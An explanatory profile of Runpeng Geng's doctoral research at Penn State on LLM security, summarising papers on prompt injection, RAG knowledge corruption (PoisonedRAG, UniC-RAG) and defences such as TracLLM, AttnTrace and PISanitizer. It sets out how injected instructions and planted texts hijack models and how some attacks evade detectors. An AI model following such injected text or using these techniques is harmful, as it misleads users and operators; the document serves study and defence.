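# Runpeng Geng: doctoral research on the security of large language models at Penn State

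## Who is Runpeng Geng, and what does the public record show?

Runpeng Geng is a doctoral student in informatics at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) who studies the security of large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text in reply to text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Geng works on attacks that make LLM-based systems produce what an attacker wants, and on defences against them. Jinyuan Jia, an assistant professor at Penn State, supervises Geng's doctorate and co-authored all ten papers that Geng had listed by May 2026, five of which had passed peer review by then.

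### Prompt injection and knowledge corruption

Most of the ten papers concern one of two problems, both of which arise because an LLM rarely works from a user's request alone. Software built on an LLM usually adds other material, called the context, such as an email, a web page or a set of search results. Strangers write much of the context, and the LLM receives it as text, just like the user's request.

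A prompt injection attack places instructions in an LLM's context so that it does the attacker's task instead of the user's. *Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses in LLM-Integrated Applications* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which Geng co-wrote as an undergraduate, calls the user's task the target task and the attacker's the injected task. In a harmless example it cites from earlier work, the target task was to translate a sentence into English, but the LLM wrote a poem about pandas for the attacker instead. The same weakness matters more in a spam filter, because the spammer writes the text that the LLM has to judge.

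Liu and colleagues define a task as an instruction and some data. The user or the application supplies the instruction, such as "translate this", while the data often come from outside. They assume that the attacker can add anything to the data, but cannot change the instruction or tamper with the LLM, and does not know which LLM the application uses. The attack succeeds if the altered data lead the application to accomplish the injected task instead of the target task. The injected task can be anything, including another task of the same kind as the user's. Earlier work had mostly gone case by case, and a single example cannot show how often an attack succeeds. This definition gives researchers a yes-or-no test for each attempt, so they can count the successes.

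Knowledge corruption is a problem for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the name for a system that fetches relevant texts from a database and has an LLM answer from them. Developers use RAG because an LLM's training data stop at some date, and because LLMs sometimes make things up. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe the process in two steps:

1. A component called the retriever turns the question and every text in the database into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that allow a program to measure how similar two texts are. It selects the texts that score as most similar to the question, up to some fixed number *k*.
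2. The LLM receives the question with those *k* texts as its context, and writes an answer.

A knowledge corruption attack adds malicious texts to the database so that the LLM gives answers the attacker chose. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the attacker wants the LLM to say, falsely, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. If the retriever picks up planted passages that say so, the LLM may well repeat the claim, even though nobody has altered the LLM or the user's question. The attacker needs a way to get texts into the database. Editing a page could be enough if the texts come from Wikipedia, but a company's private database might require an insider.

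The two attacks overlap, and Zou and colleagues adapt prompt injection to RAG for comparison. They see two differences. An injected instruction has no effect in a RAG system unless the retriever fetches it, so a knowledge corruption attack has to target the retriever as well as the LLM. A planted passage can also be an ordinary-looking false statement with no instruction in it, which they think makes it harder to detect.

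Research on both problems relies on two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended output. For Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a set of questions and a false answer to each, and the ASR is the share of those questions for which the system gives the false answer. Utility is how well the system performs the user's task, and researchers measure it with and without an attack.

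The two figures need to be read together, because an application that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but no utility. When Liu and colleagues tested existing defences, they found that those meant to prevent prompt injection either did not work or greatly reduced utility when no attack was under way. An ASR also depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A defence with a low ASR against five known attacks might still fail against a sixth designed to defeat it.

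### From Wuhan to Penn State

Geng studied at Wuhan University in China from September 2020 to June 2024 and graduated with a bachelor of engineering degree. The subject of the degree is less clear, since Geng has described it both as artificial intelligence and as computer science.

Geng began this research before graduating. The prompt injection paper first appeared in October 2023, early in Geng's final year, and Liu and colleagues list Geng's affiliation there as Wuhan University. The other four authors were at Penn State and Duke University. *PoisonedRAG* followed in February 2024, also before graduation. Geng was therefore working with Jia at least ten months before becoming Jia's student.

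Geng joined the prompt injection and RAG projects as an undergraduate, but the conference records alone would suggest that both papers were doctoral work from start to finish. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), the retitled conference version of the prompt injection paper, lists Geng under Penn State. So does *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the RAG paper.

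Geng began the doctorate in August 2024 and, according to Jia, joined the research group the same month. Liu and colleagues presented the prompt injection paper at a conference held from 14 to 16 August that year. Geng's doctorate is in informatics, at Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology, where Jia teaches. In May 2026 Geng was in the second year of the doctorate, expected to finish in May 2028, and described a focus on prompt injection, AI agents (LLM systems that carry out tasks using tools) and evaluation.

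### The ten papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where other researchers review each submission before it is accepted. Geng's five peer-reviewed papers appeared at three conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which are among the leading conferences in computer security, and the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main one for research on language processing. The other five papers were still preprints in May 2026, meaning they were public but no conference or journal had accepted them.

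Four of the ten papers present attacks: *PoisonedRAG*, *UniC-RAG*, *PISmith* (2026) and *TASO*. *UniC-RAG* covers a "universal" form of knowledge corruption. *PISmith* uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to probe defences against prompt injection. *TASO* deals with jailbreaking, which means getting an LLM to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

Another four are about finding or stopping malicious text. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) addresses context traceback, the task of finding the texts in the context that caused a given output, and *AttnTrace* takes up the same problem. *PISanitizer* removes suspected injected text before the LLM starts on the user's task, and *AgentWatcher* is a rule-based monitor for prompt injection. The remaining two papers, the 2024 prompt injection paper and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), are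 mainly about measurement. *PIArena* introduces a platform for comparing attacks and defences.

| Paper | Venue or status in May 2026 | Year | Geng's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* | USENIX Security | 2024 | Third of five |
| *PoisonedRAG* | USENIX Security | 2025 | Second of four, equal contribution with Wei Zou |
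| *TracLLM* | USENIX Security | 2025 | Third of four |
| *AttnTrace* | IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 2026 | Second of four |
| *PIArena* | ACL | 2026 | First of five, equal contribution with Chenlong Yin |
| *UniC-RAG* | Preprint | 2025 | First of four |
| *PISanitizer* | Preprint | 2025 | First of six |
| *TASO* | Preprint | 2025 | Second of five |
| *PISmith* | Preprint | 2026 | Second of four |
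| *AgentWatcher* | Preprint | By May 2026 | Third of four |

To interpret the last column, it helps to know that the first author in this field has usually done the largest share of the work and that the supervisor usually comes last, as Jia does on nine of these papers. (Neil Zhenqiang Gong of Duke is last on the tenth.) In a note of equal contribution, two or more authors declare that they share the credit that would otherwise go to the first. Wei Zou is listed before Geng on *PoisonedRAG*, but the two are joint lead authors. On *TracLLM*, the note covers Wang and Zou but not Geng.

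Geng is a lead author of four of the ten papers, counting shared leads. *PoisonedRAG* and *PIArena*, on which Geng shares the lead, have passed peer review. *UniC-RAG* and *PISanitizer*, for which Geng can claim the most individual credit as the only lead author, were still preprints in May 2026, and no conference had accepted them. This is weak evidence about their quality, since both were less than a year and a half old and review takes time. Author order also doesn't show who had which idea, so the results belong jointly to everyone who wrote the paper.

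Sources differ on who wrote one paper, *TracLLM*. Geng credits five people, including Binghui Wang of the Illinois Institute of Technology, a co-author of *PoisonedRAG*. The conference record and the preprint both list the same four people, all from Penn State, and omit Binghui Wang. The table uses the paper's list.

### Co-authors and the link to Duke

Most of this work comes out of one research group. Jia is on all ten papers, and Yanting Wang is on eight, all except the two that Geng joined as an undergraduate. Ying Chen is on four, and Wei Zou and Chenlong Yin are on three each. The three current doctoral students Jia names are Geng, Yanting Wang and Wei Zou. Wang and Zou started in August 2023, a year before Geng.

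A group this close can move quickly, because the members know one another's methods and code. They also sometimes test their own defences against their own attacks. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested *TracLLM* on attacks that included *PoisonedRAG*, and Zou, Geng and Jia had helped to build both. This is not improper, and a defence that could not cope with its developers' own attack would be a poor one. But it makes tests by people outside the group more important.

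Geng's only direct link to Duke University is one listed paper, the prompt injection paper, written with Duke researchers including Gong and Yuqi Jia (not to be confused with Jinyuan Jia). Geng lists no degree or post at Duke. The other links are through Gong's former students. According to Duke's list of them, Jinyuan Jia completed a doctorate under Gong in 2022, and Yupei Liu, the first author of the prompt injection paper, completed a master's degree the same year. The list also includes Binghui Wang, who completed a doctorate under Gong in 2019, but at Iowa State University.

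## What did the attack papers show?

Geng's first two papers tested LLMs such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which newer models have since replaced. The attacks' success rates date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak evidence of how well they would work on current systems. Later attacks on RAG still reuse much of the papers' attack designs.

### Prompt injection as a formula

Liu and colleagues, who treat the user's target task and the attacker's injected task alike as an instruction plus some data, describe the attack with a short formula:

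x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

Here xᵗ is the target data, sᵉ is the injected instruction and xᵉ is the injected data. The attack, A, combines them into the compromised data, x̃. The LLM normally receives the target instruction followed by xᵗ, but under attack it receives x̃ in place of xᵗ. The formula omits the target instruction because the attacker cannot change it.

Their main example is a hiring manager who screens résumés with an LLM. The manager asks it to answer yes or no to whether an applicant has at least three years of experience with PyTorch, a machine learning library. This request is the target instruction, and the text of the résumé is the target data. An applicant without the experience adds a line to the résumé telling the LLM to print "yes". The command to print is the injected instruction, the word "yes" is the injected data, and the résumé with the added line is the compromised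 data. If the LLM follows the line, the manager sees the same "yes" as for a qualified applicant.

The attacks differ in how they join the injected task to the target data. The simplest appends the injected task to the end of the data. Three others put something in between to suggest that the target task is over or no longer matters. Liu and colleagues' own attack, the Combined Attack, uses all three additions together.

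They tested these 5 attacks and 10 defences on 10 LLMs, and released the code as the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection. It has 7 tasks: detecting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam and summarising text. Each task served as both target and injected task, which gives 49 pairings, and they sampled 100 pairs of examples for each pairing. When both tasks were the same classification task, they chose examples with different correct answers so that they could tell which task an answer such as "not spam" came from.

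Their main measure, the attack success value, is related to the ASR. It is the LLM's score on the injected task while under attack, so it can be low simply because the LLM is bad at the task. For example, GPT-4's summaries scored 0.41 for overlap with a reference summary when the researchers requested them directly, and between 0.38 and 0.42 when they requested them through an attack. The attack worked about as well as it could have, so a score of 0.41 does not mean a 41% success rate. The researchers therefore also report a matching rate, which compares the LLM's output under attack with its output when given only the injected task.

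On GPT-4, the simplest attack, which just appends the injected task, had an average success value of 0.62, compared with about 0.75 for the Combined Attack. Across all ten LLMs, the Combined Attack averaged 0.62, with a matching rate of 0.78.

Larger LLMs tended to be more vulnerable, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The correlation between size and attack success was 0.63. With only ten LLMs, that is borderline statistically significant, so I would not conclude much from it.

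The ten defences fall into two groups of five. Some try to prevent the attack by changing the data or the instruction, and the results for GPT-4 show what that costs:

| Prevention defence | What it does | Average success value of the Combined Attack | Average change in utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 | – |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the data | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| Retokenization | Breaks rarer words in the data into smaller units | 0.41 | −0.06 |
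| Delimiters | Encloses the data in quotation marks | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| Sandwich prevention | Repeats the target instruction after the data | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Instructional prevention | Warns the LLM to ignore other instructions | 0.38 | −0.02 |

Paraphrasing stopped the most attacks, but it lowered GPT-4's grammar correction score from 0.48 to 0.01. Instructional prevention reduced performance only slightly, but it gave little protection for some tasks. When the target task was summarising, the attack still scored 0.73, compared with 0.75 without a defence.

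The other five defences try to detect compromised data. Asking GPT-4 whether the data looked safe caught every Combined Attack, but also flagged 15% to 93% of clean data, depending on the task. Two detectors used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They missed 40% to 100% of attacks because the compromised data still read like normal text. Another detector checked whether the LLM's response was a valid answer to the target task. It missed every attack on grammar correction and summarising, where almost any text could be a valid answer.

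The best detector asks the LLM to repeat a secret key while ignoring the data that follows. If the LLM doesn't repeat the key, the data probably contains an instruction that it followed instead. This method missed at most 12% of Combined Attacks for any target task and wrongly flagged at most 7% of clean data. It did much worse against some simpler attacks. When the injected task was sentiment classification and the target task was grammar correction, it missed 53% of the simplest attacks and 86% of those that only pretend the target task is complete.

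Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the ten defenses was sufficient. They also noted that even a perfect detector leaves the user without a result, because the application has to reject the data and nobody had a method for recovering the clean part of it.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

PoisonedRAG has to get its texts past the retriever, which scores the similarity of a question Q and a text T as follows:

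S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g produce the two embeddings, and Sim compares them. Zou and colleagues consider an attacker who has chosen M questions and a false answer to each, and who adds a set of malicious texts, Γ, to the database D. The attacker wants the Γ that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of *k* texts retrieved for question Qᵢ and Rᵢ is the false answer. The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the LLM gives that answer and 0 if it does not, so the whole expression is the ASR.

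The attacker would need to see the database and the LLM's internals to solve this directly, so Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for each malicious text. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be similar enough to the question to rank among the top *k*. Under the generation condition, the LLM must give the false answer when that text is its only context. A text that meets the generation condition should also have some influence when other texts are retrieved with it, though this is not guaranteed.

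The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would score very highly for similarity but contain no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each text from two parts, one for each condition.

In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot read the database and cannot inspect or query the retriever or the LLM. The attack still had an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, with PaLM 2 as the LLM. The attacker added five texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The ASR was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which uses web documents. Giving the attacker white-box access to the retriever made little difference.

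These figures come from 100 questions per dataset, all with short factual answers. A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, so it sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. For example, it counted a success when GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe but that Andrew Lloyd Webber did so in reality. When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, GPT-4's ASR on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose by one percentage point, so the error does not change the overall result.

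Comparisons with other attacks show what each condition contributes. On Natural Questions, malicious text consisting of the question alone was retrieved almost every time but had an ASR of only 3%. The false passage alone, without the part designed for retrieval, reached 69% because the retriever often failed to select it. An adapted prompt injection attack reached 62%. The full attack's advantage disappeared on HotpotQA, where the false passage alone had an ASR of 100% because it was already similar enough to the questions to be retrieved.

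Zou and colleagues also tried four defences. They took rewording and perplexity checks from work on other attacks on LLMs, and based the other two on how PoisonedRAG itself works:

- Rewording the question before retrieval cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.
- Perplexity could not separate malicious texts from clean ones, since an LLM had written the false passages in fluent prose.
- Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, because the malicious texts were all different.
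- Retrieving more texts, to dilute the malicious ones, helped considerably but did not stop the attack.

### Do the malicious texts have to outnumber the correct ones?

The success of dilution suggests a weakness in PoisonedRAG. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) base an objection on this weakness in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, arguing that the attack works only when more of the retrieved texts are malicious than give the correct answer. They add that planting that many malicious texts takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely.

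The main experiments favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five, so 96% of the retrieved texts on Natural Questions were malicious. When Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions from the same dataset without an attack, most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five.

But Zou and colleagues also found that the attack could work when malicious texts were a minority of the context. With one malicious text among the five retrieved, the black-box ASR on Natural Questions was 48%, rising to 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with five. In the dilution test, they retrieved 50 texts, of which at most five were malicious, and the ASR on HotpotQA was 41%.

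This does not quite answer the objection, because the other four texts might be clean without being correct. If they are all irrelevant, a single malicious text still outnumbers the correct ones. However, PaLM 2 answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly without an attack, presumably in most cases because the retriever had found the answer. If so, too few questions lacked a correct text to explain an ASR of 48%.

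Zhang and colleagues' own results also show that "only" is too strong. When they limited every attack to one text per question, black-box PoisonedRAG still had an ASR of 52% to 69% on Natural Questions, depending on the LLM. The balance of malicious and correct texts still matters a great deal, since PoisonedRAG's ASR dropped from 69% to 14% when they used a defence that supplied additional correct texts.

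The alternative, CorruptRAG, is more worrying. It plants one text per question instead of five, so operators can no longer rely on the difficulty of planting several. The text supports the false answer and presents the correct one as outdated. CorruptRAG's two versions had ASRs of 85% to 97% on Natural Questions, and about 80% against the defence that had nearly defeated PoisonedRAG. The attacker must know the correct answer, but that is rarely hard to find.

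Detection has improved too. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish correct answers from those caused by malicious texts. It uses the LLM's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a question and its context. The classifier caught about 98% of the answers caused by malicious texts, with false alarms usually close to 1% and occasionally as high as 7%. It worked about equally well whether the attacker had planted one text or five.

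RevPRAG requires white-box access to the LLM, so a company that rents an LLM through an online service could not run it without the provider's help. It flags bad answers but does not correct them or prevent the attack. Tan and colleagues trained it on examples of known attacks, and they acknowledge that publishing the code might lead to adaptive attacks. They tested it on fairly small LLMs, with at most 13 billion parameters.

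### One text for many questions

PoisonedRAG needs new texts for every question, so attacking a system broadly takes many texts. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a small set of texts could affect hundreds or thousands of unrelated queries. The attacker here wants the same kind of output for every query, rather than a particular false answer to each. That output could be a link to a malicious website, a harmful computer command or a refusal to answer.

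Each text now has to meet the retrieval condition for several queries. An embedding works like a position in space, and a text can be close to several queries only if those queries are close to one another. For example, no single text will be very similar to a question about medicine, one about football and one about tax. UniC-RAG therefore groups the queries by similarity and creates one text for each group.

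The size of the groups also matters. K-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, produced some groups with only a few queries and two with more than 25. A text for a large group has to compromise between too many positions, and the ASR for the 54 queries in the two large groups was only 52%. UniC-RAG keeps the groups about equal in size so that no text has to cover too many queries. On Natural Questions, with ten texts retrieved per query, random groups gave an ASR of 52%, K-means gave 71% and balanced groups of similar queries gave 84%.

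Geng and colleagues report an attack success rate of over 90% using 100 malicious texts against as many as 2,000 queries. PoisonedRAG uses five texts per question by default, so it would require 10,000 texts for 2,000 queries, or 2,000 texts with only one per question.

The 90% figure is for HotpotQA, which seems to be an unusually easy target. PoisonedRAG, given 100 texts aimed at only 100 of the 500 queries, still had an ASR of at least 69% on HotpotQA, compared with 16% to 19% on Natural Questions. UniC-RAG's ASR averaged 81% over all four datasets, with 500 queries each. Its ASR was 68% to 77% on the largest database, which has almost 48 million Wikipedia passages.

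UniC-RAG's advantage is more that it needs few texts than that it succeeds often. Geng and colleagues also tested Jamming, an earlier attack that creates a separate text for each query, using 500 texts for the 500 queries. Jamming did better on every dataset, though they describe the results as comparable. With five texts retrieved, it had an ASR of 97% on Natural Questions, against 82% for UniC-RAG. An attacker who can plant only a hundred texts therefore has a strong reason to prefer UniC-RAG, but there is little reason to prefer it when the attacker can plant text freely.

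The attack also depends on white-box access to the retriever, which black-box PoisonedRAG does not need. Geng and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that most leading retrievers are open source and that researchers should study the worst case. The assumption is reasonable for systems that use a public retriever unchanged. A company with a private retriever would be harder to attack this way, and the main results do not apply to it.

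Retrieving more texts, the defence that had weakened PoisonedRAG, generally made UniC-RAG stronger. UniC-RAG's texts are all designed to produce the same output, and a larger context can include more of them. Rewording the queries lowered the ASR from 82% to 76% on Natural Questions and from 73% to 53% on MS-MARCO. Against InstructRAG, which trains the LLM to reason about which retrieved texts to trust, UniC-RAG still had an ASR of 70% when the attack's goal was to make the LLM refuse to answer.

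A filter that looks for instructions would be a harder test for UniC-RAG, which by default uses prompt injection to control the output. When Zhang and colleagues used an LLM to screen retrieved texts, it caught 95% of those containing a plain injected instruction and cut that attack's ASR to 6%. It caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, which make false statements instead of giving instructions. An attacker could also use false statements with UniC-RAG, but a single false statement is unlikely to answer many unrelated questions.

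## How do the defence papers find malicious text?

An attacker may need only a sentence or two to mislead an LLM, and the surrounding context can run to thousands of words. Detectors that judge a whole context at once perform poorly on such long contexts. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these detectors on long contexts in *PISanitizer*. DataSentinel and AttentionTracker flagged every clean context as malicious, while Meta's PromptGuard missed between 50% and 99% of Combined Attacks, depending on the dataset.

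AttentionTracker's errors come partly from calibration. When Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, set its threshold using examples of a simpler attack, it caught every Combined Attack on one long-context dataset and wrongly flagged only 13% of clean contexts, but still missed 64% of the simpler attacks. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not locate the malicious text.

Geng's co-authored defences try to locate the malicious text in a model's context. TracLLM and AttnTrace use context traceback, which works back from a bad output to the texts that caused it. Somebody first has to notice that the output is bad, perhaps because a user complains or a fact-checking system flags it. After the traceback, the operator can delete the texts and investigate who planted them. PISanitizer sanitizes the prompt earlier, before there is an output to trace. At that stage nobody knows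 whether an attack is under way, so the method also has to leave clean contexts alone.

### TracLLM: adding and removing texts

The fastest way to find the cause of an output is to ask an LLM which texts support it. GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of PoisonedRAG's malicious texts on Natural Questions this way, but only 50% when the attacker added a line telling it not to cite them. In *TracLLM*, Wang and colleagues therefore remove some of the texts and calculate how likely the original output would have been without them. They can do this because an LLM assigns a probability to any possible output.

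One option is to remove each text in turn and measure how far the probability of the output drops. This fails when several texts could each have caused the output, because the remaining ones still produce it. It found only 24% of the malicious texts on Natural Questions, where the attacker had planted five per question. Another option is to give the LLM each text on its own, but some texts only produce the output in combination. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together imply that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither implies it alone.

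Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with both cases. The idea is to start with no context, add the texts one by one in some order, and record how much each raises the probability of the output. A text's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(T) = average over all orders of [v(R ∪ {T}) − v(R)]

Here R is the set of texts that come before T, and v is the probability of the output given those texts. In the height example, suppose v is 1 when both sentences are present and 0 otherwise. The sentence that comes second gets all the credit, and each comes second in half of the orders, so each has a value of ½. If either sentence were enough alone, the first one would get all the credit, and the values would again be ½. An irrelevant text gets 0 in both cases.

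But this method takes a lot of computation. The number of possible orders for 200 texts has 375 digits, so researchers sample a few orders at random instead. Each order still takes about 200 runs of the LLM, so 20 orders take about 4,000. On a set of stories averaging 18,409 words, this took more than 70 minutes per output.

TracLLM saves time by scoring groups of texts before it scores single ones:

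1. It splits the context in half, then splits the halves, and so on until there are more than *K* groups, where *K* is the number of texts it will report.
2. It scores each group as if it were one text, and keeps the *K* groups with the highest scores.
3. It splits each remaining group in two and returns to step 2, stopping once all *K* groups contain a single text.

With 200 texts and *K* = 5, the halving produces two groups, then four, then eight groups of 25. Eight is more than five, so the scoring begins:

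| Round | Groups scored | Texts in each group | Texts left after keeping five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 or 13 | 60 to 65 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 30 to 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 or 4 | 15 to 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |
| 6, if any pairs remain | Up to 10 | 1 | 5 |

The search scores at most 58 groups instead of 200 separate texts, so 20 random orders would take no more than 1,160 runs. On the long stories, TracLLM took about 11 minutes per output.

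Wang and colleagues also changed the scores in two ways. A text may matter only in the orders where its partner comes before it, so they average only the largest 20% of its contributions. They also run the search with three scoring methods (Shapley values, removing each text, and testing each text alone) and use the highest score that a text receives.

TracLLM found 89% of PoisonedRAG's malicious texts on Natural Questions, where each context had 50 retrieved texts. Testing each text alone found almost as many, 87%, and took 2 seconds instead of 144. TracLLM's advantage was larger in harder cases. With one malicious text per question, it found 92% on average over three datasets, compared with 78% for testing texts alone. When a knowledge corruption attack relied on two texts together, TracLLM found 91% and testing texts alone found 36%.

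The paper also contains a proof that TracLLM finds every responsible text under certain assumptions. One is that the output appears exactly when all the responsible texts are present, or exactly when at least one is. Another is that *K* is at least the number of responsible texts. The Natural Questions test nearly met these conditions, with five malicious texts that could generally each cause the false answer, but TracLLM still missed 11% of them. Real LLMs don't follow the first assumption exactly, and TracLLM only estimates the Shapley values.

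TracLLM also reports *K* texts regardless of how many are malicious. If the attacker planted one and *K* is five, at least four of the reported texts are innocent. An investigator would have to check the reported texts by hand, although deleting all five may do little harm. With three malicious texts per question on Natural Questions, deleting the five reported texts cut the ASR from 50% to 7%. Without an attack, the false answers appeared 5% of the time.

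### AttnTrace: using the LLM's attention weights

TracLLM is slow because it runs the LLM on so many altered contexts. AttnTrace instead relies mainly on attention weights, which the LLM calculates anyway. An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it produces, it calculates an attention weight for every earlier token, which indicates how much that earlier token influences the new one. Each layer has many components called attention heads that calculate these weights in parallel, and within each head the weights add up to 1.

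The obvious method is to average the attention weights between a text's tokens and the output. On HotpotQA, this found 75% of PoisonedRAG's malicious texts. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the attention within a text falls on a few tokens, such as full stops, and suspect that the LLM uses these to gather information about the whole sentence. The other tokens mostly add noise, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each text.

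Malicious texts also split the model's attention among themselves. If ten equally influential tokens share the attention, each has a weight of at most 0.1, so an attacker who plants more texts makes each one look less important. To counter this, AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the texts and repeats the process 30 times, drawing a new sample each time. A text's final score is its average over the 30 rounds, counting zero for any round that leaves it out. If 5 of 50 texts are malicious, each sample of 20 contains two of them on average, so fewer malicious texts share the attention.

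For knowledge corruption on HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. Precision is the share of reported texts that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious texts that the method reported. AttnTrace took about 8 seconds per output and TracLLM took 135. For prompt injection, the two methods were often similarly accurate. On the long stories, recall was 0.85 for AttnTrace and 0.84 for TracLLM. The main gain was speed, with AttnTrace taking 44 seconds and TracLLM 645.

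Companies that sell access to an LLM usually keep its attention weights private. AttnTrace therefore feeds the same context and output to an open LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and uses that model's attention weights instead. When GPT-5 was the LLM under attack, AttnTrace still found 97% of PoisonedRAG's texts on Natural Questions.

Wang and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on a real case of prompt injection. The news organisation Nikkei had found that researchers from 14 universities hid instructions in their papers, in white or tiny text, to get favourable reviews from LLMs. This could affect real decisions, since the AAAI 2026 conference uses an LLM to write a review of each submission. Wang and colleagues took one such paper from the internet and had GPT-4o-mini write a review, which strongly recommended acceptance. They divided the paper's 18,350 words into segments of 100 words. AttnTrace took 36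 seconds and gave its highest score to the segment with the hidden instruction. This was a fairly easy case, since the instruction was an open demand for a positive review, partly in capitals, and a simple keyword search might have found it too.

An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write text that controls the output while drawing little of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues used an automated search to optimise malicious texts for both goals, and AttnTrace still identified the malicious text in every successful attack. It did somewhat worse when they split an instruction into four pieces and scattered them through the context, finding 77% to 87% of the pieces when it reported five texts per output.

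### PISanitizer: obeying the attacker on purpose

PISanitizer also uses attention weights, but it has to work without a bad output. Running the user's task first and deleting the text that draws the most attention can remove the facts behind a correct answer, because they draw attention too. When Geng and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA with no attack, utility fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

PISanitizer gives the context to a separate LLM, by default Llama 3.1 8B, and tells it to do whatever the context says. The prompt leaves out the user's question, so an instruction should stand out, but the facts needed to answer the question should not. The separate LLM produces only one token. PISanitizer uses the attention weights behind that token to clean the context and passes only the cleaned context to the main LLM, so it does no harm if the separate LLM obeys the attacker.

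Each token *k* in the context gets a score:

sₖ = maxₗ [(1/H) Σₕ aₖˡʰ]

Here aₖˡʰ is the token's attention weight in head *h* of layer *l*, and H is the number of heads in a layer. PISanitizer averages the weights over the heads in each layer, then takes the highest layer average. Only some layers respond strongly to an injected instruction, so averaging over all the layers would weaken the signal.

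In an invented example, an LLM has two layers with two heads each. One token has weights of 0.001 and 0.003 in the first layer, and 0.010 and 0.030 in the second. The layer averages are 0.002 and 0.020, so the token's score is 0.020. A plain average of all four weights would be only 0.011.

Now suppose this is token 406 in a context of 1,000 tokens. PISanitizer smooths the scores along the context, so that a run of high scores counts for more than a single odd one, and then looks for peaks:

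| Peak at token | Smoothed score | What PISanitizer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.003 | Ignores it, since the score is below 0.005 |
| 400 | 0.012 | Groups it with 406 |
| 406 | 0.015 | Groups it with 400 and 413 |
| 413 | 0.009 | Groups it with 406 |
| 700 | 0.006 | Keeps it as a separate group |

PISanitizer groups peaks that are less than 10 tokens apart, because an injected instruction is usually a run of neighbouring words. It then picks the group with the highest unsmoothed score, which is 0.020 at token 406. That score is above the threshold of 0.01, so PISanitizer deletes the tokens in that group.

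PISanitizer removes only one group at a time, and the attacker may have planted several instructions, so it repeats the process on the shortened context. If the highest score is now 0.007, it stops. Otherwise it continues for up to five passes.

When Geng and colleagues dropped the grouping and applied the same threshold to each token separately, utility on HotpotQA without an attack fell from 0.59 to 0.54. Raising the threshold to 0.05 restored utility but let the Combined Attack succeed 16% of the time.

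They tested PISanitizer on six datasets from LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, using 100 samples from each. The tasks were answering questions, summarising reports and news, completing code, and matching a summary to the right paragraph. With Llama 3.1 8B as the main LLM, the Combined Attack on HotpotQA had an ASR of 0.66 without a defence and 0.01 with PISanitizer. Utility under attack rose from 0.24 to 0.59, the same as with no attack. Across the six datasets and six kinds of attack, the ASR with PISanitizer never exceeded 0.04. Cleaning a context took about 1.8 seconds.

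Code completion did not fully recover. Its utility was 0.37 under the Combined Attack, compared with 0.42 without an attack. Geng and colleagues suspect that PISanitizer deleted a few clean tokens that the task needed. About 20% of the tokens it removed during attacks were clean, although it removed less than one token on average from contexts with no attack.

Stronger LLMs sometimes needed the defence less. Without protection, GPT-5 followed the Combined Attack on HotpotQA only 1% of the time. But GPT-4.1 followed it 73% of the time when completing code, and PISanitizer reduced this to zero.

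### Does a stronger attack give itself away?

Geng and colleagues argue that PISanitizer puts the attacker in a dilemma, because the better an instruction is at making an LLM obey, the more attention it should attract and the more likely PISanitizer is to delete it. Their results on HotpotQA offer only weak support for this, since the plainest attack got through in 4 cases in 100 and the Combined Attack in 1.

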